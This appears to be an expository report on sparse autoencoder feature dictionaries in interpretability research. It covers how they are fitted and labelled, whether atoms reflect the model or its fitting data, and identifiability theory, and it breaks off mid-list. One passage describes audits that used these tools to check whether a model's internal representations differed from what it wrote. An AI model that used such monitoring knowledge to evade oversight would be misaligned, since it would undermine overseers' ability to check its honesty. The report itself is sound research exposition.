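# When feature dictionaries describe the model and when they describe the data used to fit them

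## How a feature dictionary is fitted to a network's activations

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in the space of a neural network's internal states. Researchers use these lists to find out which concepts a network represents. One direction might correspond to legal language, another to the apostrophe in a possessive. To compile the list, they usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network trained on the internal states of the larger one. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a model does from its inner workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the method's mathematics to neuroscientists of the 1990s, who broke natural images into sparse sums of basic patterns and compared the patterns with cells in the visual cortex. Two influential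 papers applied the idea to language models in 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic).

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, one of the small open models that Cunningham and colleagues studied. They took activations mainly from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Bricken and colleagues used activations from the neurons inside a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately.

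The simplest way to read an activation, one neuron at a time, mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues examined, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore turned from single neurons to directions in activation space, which can combine many neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction. Projecting an activation onto that direction then measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented this way, but substantial evidence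 against the claim that all of them are. Some concepts seem to need curved or multi-dimensional structures.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. Reading one concept off the activation then also picks up traces of concepts with overlapping directions. This interference stays small if concepts are sparse, with only a few present at any one token. If the hypothesis is right, a dictionary has to be overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the space has dimensions.

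Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not establish it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token, and a network with one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the field misread its classic examples of polysemantic neurons in image models. Barez and colleagues caution that dictionary methods can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, so an interpretable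 dictionary does not prove that the network stored its concepts in superposition.

### One activation as a sum of atoms

Each direction in a dictionary is an atom. The list of coefficients that states which atoms are active for one activation, and how strongly, is its code. A toy case with three dimensions and four atoms shows how the two fit together. Let the atoms, all of length one, be

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (⅔, ⅔, ⅓),

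and let the activation be x = (4, 2, 1). Then x = 2a₁ + 3a₄, so its code is (2, 0, 0, 3). The same activation is also 4a₁ + 2a₂ + 1a₃, with the code (4, 2, 1, 0). With more atoms than dimensions there are always infinitely many such solutions, and the equation alone cannot choose among them. Sparsity can. In this dictionary only one code reproduces x exactly with two atoms, and it is the first.

Finding that code requires a search, even when the atoms are known. Projecting x onto each of the four atoms gives 4, 2, 1 and about 4.33 instead of (2, 0, 0, 3), because a₄ overlaps with the other three. The search has to correct for this overlap, and its exact form is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

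### The fitting procedure

In practice the atoms are unknown too, so researchers have to find them together with the codes. They first choose a body of text, the fitting data, then run the network on it and store the activations from one layer. Cunningham and colleagues fitted some of their dictionaries to about 7 million activations from the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, a large public text collection. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a model trained on the Pile, and reported that more data made the features look sharper. Their layer had 512 neurons, and their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 atoms.

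The sparse autoencoder then has two parts. The encoder computes a code from an activation in one pass, z = ReLU(Wx + c), where W is a matrix of learned weights, c a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as Dz, usually plus a constant vector. The columns of D are the atoms. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small on average over the stored activations:

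‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is a constant λ, set by the researcher, times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the toy case the two codes reconstruct x equally well, but the coefficients of the first add up to 5 and those of the second to 7, so the first has the lower penalty. Counting the active atoms would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes only in jumps, so the gradient methods that train neural networks cannot use it. Researchers also hold the atoms at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening the atoms to match, with no gain in sparsity.

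The penalty is known to make coefficients too small, an effect called shrinkage. If an activation is exactly three times one atom, the coefficient that minimises (3 − z)² + λz is 3 − λ/2 rather than 3. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. Instead, the encoder keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation and sets the others to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for k. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each atom and sets coefficients below it to zero.

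Bricken and colleagues used an autoencoder for two reasons, although the older literature on sparse coding offers stronger algorithms that search for the best code for each activation. The first reason was that an autoencoder scales better. The second was that the dictionary is supposed to describe the network, and a strong enough algorithm might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot extract. An encoder built much like one of the network's own layers should have about the same power as they do. This is a sensible precaution, but it only limits the encoder and doesn't ensure that the network uses the directions the encoder finds.

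Both terms of the objective concern the stored activations, and neither refers to what the later layers do with them or to the model's output. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, therefore treat recovery of the true underlying structure as a separate result that a low loss does not guarantee. Bricken and colleagues saw the omission as an advantage, because it leaves an atom's effect on the output available as an independent check.

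### Four things that determine a dictionary

One can write the outcome of a fit as a function of four inputs:

D̂ = F(θ, P, m, s)

Here θ is the network's weights, and P is the distribution of texts from which the fitting data come. The method's settings, m, include the layer, the number of atoms, the kind of encoder and the value of λ or k. The random seed, s, determines the autoencoder's starting values and the order of the fitting data. People who interpret an atom want to learn about θ, so they need to know which of the four the atom reflects.

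The effects of the weights and the texts are hard to separate because the autoencoder receives only the activations they produce together. Suppose that the network in the toy case uses a₁ and a₄ as separate variables, but that in the chosen corpus the two concepts nearly always occur together in the proportion 2 to 3. A single atom pointing along (4, 2, 1) would then rebuild those activations with one coefficient of √21, about 4.58, while the correct pair would need coefficients that sum to 5. The penalty would therefore be lower for the merged atom, and a corpus in which the concepts occurred apart would remove much of that advantage.

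The settings can matter a great deal even when the weights and texts stay fixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial activations generated from 128 known atoms, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the atoms at k = 20 but 23.4% at k = 50. Changing the dictionary size can cause feature splitting. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an atom that is active on the word "bank" in a small dictionary may split into separate atoms for investment banks and river banks in a larger one. Neither dictionary is wrong about the activations, and it is not obvious that either matches the level of detail of the network's own concepts. Barez and colleagues also report that SAE training is sensitive to starting values, which depend on the seed.

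Researchers disagree about what an atom must do to count as a feature of the model. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. But they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a structure counts as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and causally affects that concept's expression.

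### How atoms get their names

Each atom in a fitted dictionary is a list of numbers with no label. To label one, researchers run the network on a body of text, record the atom's coefficient at every token, and collect the passages where the coefficient is highest. A person or a language model then looks for what those passages have in common.

Cunningham and colleagues automated the procedure with a method that Bills and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, read passages on which an atom was active and wrote a short description. A language model then used the description to predict the atom's coefficients on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual values is the description's score, so that 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. For the first five atoms in the dictionary of one layer, in arbitrary order, the results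 were:

| Description (abridged) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

On average, the atoms scored well above single neurons and above the directions that older statistical methods found, though the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost gone in the last. The table is a useful check on the tidy labels that published features usually have. The "legal terms" label, for example, has a correlation of 0.19, which means it accounts for very little of when the atom is active.

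Labels can also be too broad. Cunningham and colleagues found an atom that was active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other atoms covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Removing the first atom from the activation most reduced the prediction of a following "s", which fits the possessive and words like "let's". Measuring the atom's effect on the output gave a narrower and better description than listing the tokens on which it was active.

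*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes current pipelines that follow the same basic recipe, with explanations drawn from high-activation examples and tested on held-out activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence, and ask for tests on passages that resemble the concept without containing it. Even with those tests, the corpus both shapes the atom and supplies the examples used to name it. An atom labelled "legal terms" from English web pages could be just as active on liturgical Latin, and nobody would notice if the corpus contained none.

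### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a statement is false, labels a set of texts for it, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the same activations. The most common classifier is a single direction w and a threshold, and it classifies an activation x as positive when the projection of x onto w exceeds the threshold. A probe detects only the property the researcher chose, whereas an SAE needs no labels and its atoms may include concepts that nobody had listed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They see a stronger case for a dictionary in open-ended discovery and in work that uses one set of features to answer many questions. Like a dictionary, a probe depends on the data used to fit it, and it also depends on the labels.

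### Present uses

Researchers no longer have to fit their own dictionaries, because public ones exist for several open models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues survey use dictionary atoms to detect unsupported answers, control the language in which a model replies, suppress dangerous knowledge, and trace how a model reaches an answer.

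Dictionaries have had a more experimental role in safety assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report on pre-release tests, lists SAE features among several interpretability methods that the company tried as practical tools in the alignment assessment. The same audit also used natural language autoencoders, a newer technique that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). By September, investigators were using this newer technique to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote, as reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

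Research aims have changed along with the tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models into components to monitoring and investigating incidents. Anthropic still uses dictionaries in research, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June included preliminary work on SAEs that average over whole turns of a conversation. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, still depends on the four inputs, because it also learns by reconstructing activations from one network on texts that somebody chose.

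## Features of the data, of the activations and of the model

Researchers use "feature" to mean at least three things: a regularity in the texts, a convenient way to describe the activations, or a variable in the network's computation. A fitted atom can be any or all of these, so the meanings are easy to confuse. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the entries of a code "latents" instead, because researchers have not yet shown that these entries match the network's features.

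### Three definitions

The layer under study divides the network into two parts. The first part turns a text t into an activation x = f(t), and the second turns x into an output y = g(x). Training the network sets the weights of both parts, but a sparse autoencoder receives only the values of x.

A *data feature* is structure in the activations that comes from the inputs and would be there without any learned computation. Even if f had random weights, the activations for apostrophes would differ from those for other tokens, and a dictionary could learn that difference.

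An *activation feature* is a direction that helps to describe the statistics of the activations, whether or not g uses it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this definition more precise by using the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. The total includes the bits needed for the dictionary, the codes and the remaining error, so an atom is worth including if it saves more bits than it adds.

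A *model feature* is a direction or variable that g uses. The Apollo definition is based on the causal graph of the whole network, in which each feature is a node and an edge joins two nodes if one takes part in computing the other. The model features are the ones given by the decomposition with the simplest graph, meaning the fewest edges and separate modules for circuits (groups of connected parts) that do different jobs. Neither definition provides a practical way to find the minimum in a large network, but both are useful because they specify what a dictionary should match.

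Some atoms may not be features of the data, the activations or the model, because the fitting objective itself favours certain dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that any optimal solution of the usual penalised objective must meet. One condition is that no atom is active only when another is. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both an atom for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, and a narrower atom for the digits inside base64 text. Dorrell attributes feature splitting to this condition. The network may well use both the general and the narrower feature, and the loss of the general atom in a larger dictionary is not evidence against this.

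### Four cases where the descriptions come apart

The Apollo authors argue that a dictionary fitted to one layer is likely to return features of the activations rather than features of the model, and support this with four invented examples.

In the simplest case, a network receives two numbers and computes some function of them. The two numbers always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but the network treats them as independent. Its activations also lie on a curve, because they are transformed inputs. A decomposition that exploits the curve gives a shorter description of the activations, and a researcher who found it might think the network uses the curve too. Real text is full of such relationships, and a finite network cannot have learned to use all of them. A complete account of its activations could therefore be much harder to give than a complete account of its computation.

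In the second case the network does use the curve, but at a different resolution. The curve runs through a ten-dimensional space, and an SAE covers it with 500 atoms, each active on a short segment. The later layers use 100 directions, which represent most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does and a few important stretches much more finely. The activations contain the points on the curve, but no information about which stretches matter to the later layers.

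They don't determine the number of atoms either. On a circle of radius one, with n evenly spaced atoms and one active at a time, the largest reconstruction error is sin(π/n), so adding atoms always improves the fit. The error is about 0.031 for 100 atoms and 0.006 for 500. In a small experiment reported in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs slightly lowered their total loss by covering a circle with more atoms, each active more rarely. At the input to the first layer of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, the Apollo researchers found a set of atoms that similarly cover a curve. The curve encodes each token's position in the text.

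The third case concerns combinations. The activations represent a red square, a blue square, a red circle or a blue circle, and the later layers read colour and shape separately. Give each colour and each shape its own direction, all perpendicular and of length one, and let the activation for a red square be the sum of "red" and "square". Two dictionaries of the same size then reconstruct every activation perfectly:

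| | Separate atoms | Combined atoms |
|---|---|---|
| The four atoms | red, blue, square, circle | red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle |
| Atoms active per object | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the coefficients | 2 | √2, about 1.41 |
| Match to what later layers read | yes | no |

The sparsity penalty favours the combined atoms, and adjusting its strength won't change that. A method could be built to look for one colour plus one shape, but the Apollo paper calls this cheating, because the researcher would have to know the structure beforehand.

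SAEs don't always find combinations. If each of two factors usually has several elements active at once, there are more active pairs than active elements. With three active in each factor, for example, there are nine pairs but six elements. A well-tuned SAE then learns the separate elements, but the network could still be using the pairs because they suit its later computations. Sparsity can therefore lead an SAE to learn combinations when the network uses separate elements, or separate elements when the network uses combinations.

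The last case is about by-products of a computation. A layer of ten neurons has to approximate u² from a number u, and the next layer reads the result. For u between 0 and 10, the neurons can compute ReLU(u), ReLU(u − 1), …, ReLU(u − 9), whose sum with weights w = (1, 2, 2, …, 2) approximates u². At u = 3, the neurons' values are 3, 2, 1 and seven zeros, and the weighted sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The result is exact at every whole number and off by at most a quarter in between.

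The activations have ten dimensions here, but the next layer's output depends only on their projection onto w. A change in any direction perpendicular to w, such as (2, −1, 0, …, 0), leaves the output unchanged. The activations still vary in those directions, so an SAE will use atoms to represent that variation, and nothing in its training objective favors returning w.

The output weights of this small network make w easy to find, so the Apollo paper extends the case to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each with ten neurons. Each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average, and the functions' ten-dimensional spaces overlap. Atoms fitted to such a layer might look quite interpretable, since each would be active mostly on inputs related to one function, but their connections to the next layer would still be complicated.

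### The argument, premise by premise

The cases support an argument that one can set out in five steps:

1. The purpose of the dictionary is to find model features, the variables that g uses.
2. A dictionary fitted to one layer depends on the activations at that layer and on the researcher's settings. It does not depend on g.
3. The same activations are compatible with different versions of g, which use different variables.
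4. The method therefore returns the same dictionary for networks with different model features, and it must be wrong about some of them.
5. In real networks the mismatch is common enough, and large enough, to mislead.

The colour-and-shape case establishes the third step. The activations at the cut would be identical whether the later layers read colour and shape separately or had a separate response to each of the four objects. The fourth step follows, and no amount of data or compute can change this, because the information that would distinguish the two cases is not in the activations.

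The fifth step is an empirical claim, and invented cases can't establish it. There is some reason to expect the mismatch to be smaller in practice, because training adjusts f and g together. The activations that f produces are therefore suited to what g does with them, and their statistics provide at least indirect evidence about g. When a commenter remarked that the Apollo post contained no knockdown argument against the approach, one of its authors agreed and added that this was why the title didn't include "is doomed".

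They recommend bringing information about the rest of the network into the decomposition. Some existing methods partly do this. A transcoder learns sparse atoms that predict a layer's output from its input, a crosscoder shares one dictionary between several layers, and an end-to-end SAE accounts for the effect on the network's output during fitting. Another approach decomposes the weights instead of the activations.

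None of these automatically solves the problem. A commenter pointed out that if a layer only rotates the curve from the first case, a transcoder or crosscoder will still split the curve into atoms, even though neither layer uses it. The authors agreed that the standard versions have this weakness.

### Objections and replies

Several researchers who discussed the post accepted its cases but not its conclusion. One argued that a readable dictionary is valuable even if the network groups its concepts differently. Somebody who learns that a network represents red squares has learned a lot, and can then use the later layers to work out whether the network treats colour and shape separately. On this view, the dictionaries in the second and third cases identify the right concepts but group them incorrectly.

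The reply was that the same defence would cover the raw neurons, since they contain all the information with no reconstruction error, and one could in principle work out everything else from the later layers. But working out everything else is the whole task of a decomposition. The objector answered that knowing which human concepts a network represents, without their exact structure, is far better than knowing neither, but doubted that SAEs achieve even this.

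The objection seems right for an inventory of what a network represents on familiar inputs, but it is weaker when the inputs change. Suppose the fitting data contained red squares, blue squares and blue circles, but no red circles. Three atoms, one for each combination, would describe those data perfectly. A red circle then equals the red square minus the blue square plus the blue circle, and an encoder with non-negative coefficients cannot subtract. The dictionary would therefore have no correct code for the red circle, even though later layers that read colour and shape separately would handle it as usual.

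Another commenter proposed settling the question by intervention. If changing an activation along some direction has the expected effect on the output, the network presumably uses that direction. If the output doesn't change, the direction is probably structure in the data that plays no causal part. This works well for the first case, where moving the two numbers off their curve would show that the network's output doesn't depend on the curve.

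The proposal included caveats. The best direction for detecting a concept is generally not the best one for changing it, because features overlap and pushing along one also moves the others. A direction can also affect the output merely because it feeds into other variables, which are the ones the network has learned to use. Someone replying in the discussion asked how an intervention could distinguish a true model feature from a direction that is only close to one.

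In the squaring layer, for example, adding 1 to the third neuron changes the output by 2 because the third entry of w is 2. The test would therefore count the third neuron as causal, along with every other neuron and nearly every direction that is not exactly perpendicular to w. A visible effect shows only that a direction overlaps with something the later layers read, which may be a different direction.

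Gradients work better in this small case. A commenter who had run a similar example noted that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is always a multiple of w, so collecting gradients reveals the right direction. But the gradient contains information about g, so this result supports the post's main claim.

### Whether a network has a definite list of features

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) doubts an assumption made so far in this report, that a network has a fixed set of model features for a dictionary to match or miss. Smith works on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but wrote in a personal capacity.

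In the essay, Smith separates two assumptions that are often made together. One is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all or nearly all the features a network uses are directions. The other is that each of those directions has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of atoms would completely describe the network. Smith accepts that many features are directions but thinks both assumptions are probably false in their strong form.

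The assumption about meaning is problematic even for ordinary concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a bundle of breeds, and a dictionary can represent it either way. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary can learn nine combinations where the network uses six variables, and in the limit it can assign an atom to every data point. A network might also keep a variable like a program's loop counter, which matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the text. Smith holds that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. In small Pythia models, some atoms helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the passages that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific.

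The objection to the first assumption is that a system can represent something tacitly, without containing a variable for it. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations gave that move a better expected result. The program then contains the decision but perhaps no statement of the reasons. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in ways that spread its genes without internally representing that goal. If a language model pursued a goal this way, even a perfect dictionary would have no atom for it.

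Smith later reviewed the essay, judged it too cautious and wrote that its title should have said the hypothesis is wrong. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we can ask what understands the feature, and so on without end. This regress counts against the idea that features have meanings of their own, but it is less of a problem for the view that a network computes with directions that need not mean anything to people.

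Even a network with definite features might not have a dictionary that captures them all. Interpretability researchers have discussed a network that represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space, whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the furriness direction to apply rules about furry things. Both kinds of direction are model features by the definition above, but no dictionary can have all 1,050 readings as its coefficients. An activation is already the sum of its animals and also the sum of its attributes, so adding the two sums would count everything twice. Critics answered that if "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the attributes are the real units. But a description in attributes alone would turn a simple look-up of facts about elephants into fifty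 connections.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best recent case for a definite list in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms from some well-behaved list, and that the inputs cover every combination of K atoms in sufficient variety. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active atoms, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active atoms for some input. Their example is someone who sees a tree by a pavement every day and coins a single word for the pair, which saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own.

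They also derive predictions and test them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms had a close match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 atoms. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that atoms just keep becoming finer as dictionaries grow.

These results do not fully answer the Apollo argument. Peng and colleagues define their atoms by how they describe activations, with no reference to later use, so the theorem gives conditions for a definite list of activation features. Their tests can't show whether the models use those features, because the vectors they studied are the models' final outputs, which no later layer reads. The theorem's assumption about combinations also excludes the colour-and-shape case, where red and blue never occur together. *Math for AI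 safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, treats it as an open question whether an SAE recovers what a network uses or imposes convenient coordinates, for a similar reason. Classical uniqueness results require well-spread combinations of features, but the features in real networks tend to occur together.

If a network has no definite list of features, it makes little sense to ask whether a dictionary contains *the* features of that network. We can still ask how well a description in terms of a dictionary's atoms predicts what the network does, on which inputs, and in how much detail. Two different dictionaries can both do well on this test. How much the lack of a definite list matters depends on the purpose. Smith distinguishes between finding an example of worrying behaviour, for which a single good direction may be enough, and guaranteeing that a network is safe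 because someone has checked all of its features, which does require a list.

### Three tests

The definitions suggest experiments that can be run without first settling whether a complete list exists. Two of them refit the dictionary after changing one input to D̂ = F(θ, P, m, s), either the texts P or the weights θ.

A researcher can test whether atoms depend on the data by fitting one dictionary on texts from P and another on texts from a different distribution P′, with the same network and settings. Two atoms match if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, which Peng and colleagues set at 0.7. An atom without a match may be specific to the first corpus, or its concept may just be rare in the second. Refitting on the same data with a new seed also changes some atoms, so the comparison needs that change as a baseline. A match doesn't show that an atom is a model feature, because both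 corpora may contain the same regularity and the network may not use it in either.

**One test changes the weights and keeps the data.** The researcher replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random and fits a new dictionary on the same texts. Directions in the two networks aren't comparable, so the natural measure is whether two atoms are active on the same tokens. Structure that appears in both dictionaries doesn't need learned computation and is by definition a data feature, though the trained network may still use it, as it surely uses apostrophes. Structure that disappears with random weights depended on training, but later layers don't necessarily read it, since the by-products in the squaring layer would disappear too. One participant in the Apollo discussion suggested a stricter control, in which the random weight matrices keep the eigenvalues of the trained ones,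 so that a difference in the scale of the activations can't explain the result.

To **intervene on the feature**, the researcher leaves the weights and the input alone, adds a multiple of the atom to the activation or removes the atom's contribution, and compares g before and after. Of the three experiments, only this one involves g directly, so it is the closest to the definition of a model feature. It shows use only on the inputs tested. To avoid the trap in the squaring layer, the researcher also has to compare the atom with other directions. In that layer, a step of length one along w changes the output by about 6.1, the same step along the third neuron changes it by 2, and a step perpendicular to w does not change it.

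## When hidden sources can be recovered from their mixtures

Refitting a dictionary shows whether its features change, but not whether unlimited activation data and a perfect fitting method would be enough to determine them. Statisticians have studied the general problem for decades, asking when observed mixtures of hidden quantities, called sources, determine those sources. An activation is such a mixture if it is a weighted sum of concept directions.

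### What identifiability means

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions P_φ, one for each value of its parameters φ. The model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions:

if P_φ = P_φ′, then φ = φ′.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023), a review of the theory, illustrates identifiability with two models of a coin. The first model's only parameter is the probability of heads. Enough tosses reveal that probability, so the model is identifiable. In the second, a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of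 4, and no number of tosses can distinguish them.

Identifiability is a property of the model, not the estimation method, so a better algorithm can't help when two answers predict exactly the same data. The strict definition is also stronger than most purposes require. For example, we can treat two dictionaries as the same if they differ only in the order of their atoms. Most theorems therefore establish identifiability up to some class of changes, and it is important to check how large that class is.

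A dictionary is statistically identifiable if independent fits to the same distribution give nearly the same dictionary and codes, and structurally identifiable if the fit recovers the true underlying variables. Structural identifiability is harder to achieve, because a method could return the same wrong dictionary every time. It is also possible only if there are true variables to recover.

### Independent sources in a linear mixture

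Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classic case. Its model is

x = As,

where x is the vector of measurements, s is the vector of hidden sources and A is an unknown mixing matrix. (In the formula for a fitted dictionary, s stood for the random seed. Here it stands for the sources.) In the dictionary setting, x is the activation, the columns of A are the atoms and s is the code. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. The standard illustration is a room with two speakers and two microphones, where each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices.

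No method can remove certain ambiguities, though they matter little in practice. Forré (2026) writes them out in full in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. The mixtures stay the same if one doubles a column of A and halves the matching source, reorders the columns together with the sources, or moves a constant out of a source and into an offset.

Gaussian sources, meaning sources with a normal distribution, cause a more serious problem. Take two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

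p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so its contours are circles. Rotating the pair by any angle leaves the density unchanged. The rotated variables are again independent and Gaussian, but each is now a blend of the two originals, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the true sources. One can reach the same conclusion by counting. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero contains no information beyond its variances and covariances. Two measurements have three of these numbers, and A has four unknown entries.

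A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so it is a reasonable rough model of a sparse source, which is usually near zero and occasionally large. Two independent Laplace sources with variance 1 have a joint density proportional to e^(−√2(|s₁| + |s₂|)), whose contours are diamonds with their corners on the axes. A rotation moves the corners, so it changes the distribution.

Kurtosis turns this difference into a number. For a variable y with mean zero, the excess kurtosis is

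κ(y) = E[y⁴] / E[y²]² − 3,

where E denotes the average. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and 3 for a Laplace variable. Now let y = s₁ cos α + s₂ sin α be the projection of the two Laplace sources at angle α. Because the sources are independent and have variance 1,

κ(y) = 3(cos⁴ α + sin⁴ α).

At 0 degrees, y is the first source and its excess kurtosis is 3. The kurtosis falls to 1.875 at 30 degrees and to its minimum of 1.5 at 45 degrees, where y contains equal parts of both sources. It rises to 3 again at 90 degrees, where y is the second source.

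This suggests a way to separate the sources. One first transforms the measurements linearly so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation unknown. One then computes the excess kurtosis at every angle and keeps the two angles where it peaks. If the sources were Gaussian, it would be zero at every angle and there would be no peak. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain the principle through the central limit theorem. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian projections are the sources. Kurtosis is only one way to measure how far a projection is from Gaussian. Forré notes that the theory needs sources that are not Gaussian, which is a weaker requirement than non-zero excess kurtosis.

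Comon proved the general result in 1994. If the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and A is square and invertible, then the distribution of x determines A up to the order and scale of its columns. Inverting A then gives the sources. One Gaussian source is allowed because the ambiguity comes from rotating two or more Gaussian sources together. Darmois and Skitovich had proved the essential mathematical facts in the 1950s. Forré proves that the sources remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise of any covariance, as long as there are no more sources than measurements and no source contains an independent Gaussian part.

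### More sources than measurements

Comon's theorem assumes as many measurements as sources, but a feature dictionary usually has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Eriksson and Koivunen analysed the case of more sources than measurements in 2004. If no source is Gaussian and no two columns of the mixing matrix A lie along the same line, the distribution of x still determines A up to the order and scale of its columns, but it no longer determines the values of the sources behind a particular measurement.

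Suppose there are three independent Laplace sources and two measurements, and the columns of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. Often only one source is large, so a scatter plot of x has three arms, one along each column. With enough data, we can recover A from the directions of the arms. But the measurement (1, 1) could have come from the sources (1, 1, 0), from (0, 0, √2), or from infinitely many other combinations. Some are more probable than others given the distributions of the sources, but we can't tell which one occurred.

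Interpretability researchers usually want to know which concepts are active in a given activation, and a correct list of atoms isn't enough to determine that. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. A network can encode every concept linearly even though no linear map recovers them all. In the example, linear recovery would need a matrix W with WA equal to the 3 × 3 identity, which is impossible because A maps the three concepts into only two dimensions. Sparsity can still single out one code, as it did in the toy dictionary, if the dictionary and the data meet certain conditions.

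### Nonlinear mixtures

The path from the hidden sources to an activation runs through a writer and many layers of a network, and it may not be linear. Suppose the activation is x = h(s), where s is the vector of sources and h can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that the sources are then almost completely undetermined if we assume only that they are independent.

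Their proof builds independent variables out of any data whatsoever. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the construction, which goes back to Darmois, as a generalisation of the Gram–Schmidt method for making vectors perpendicular. It has three steps:

1. Replace the first measurement by its rank, y₁ = F(x₁), the proportion of the data that lies below it. This rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
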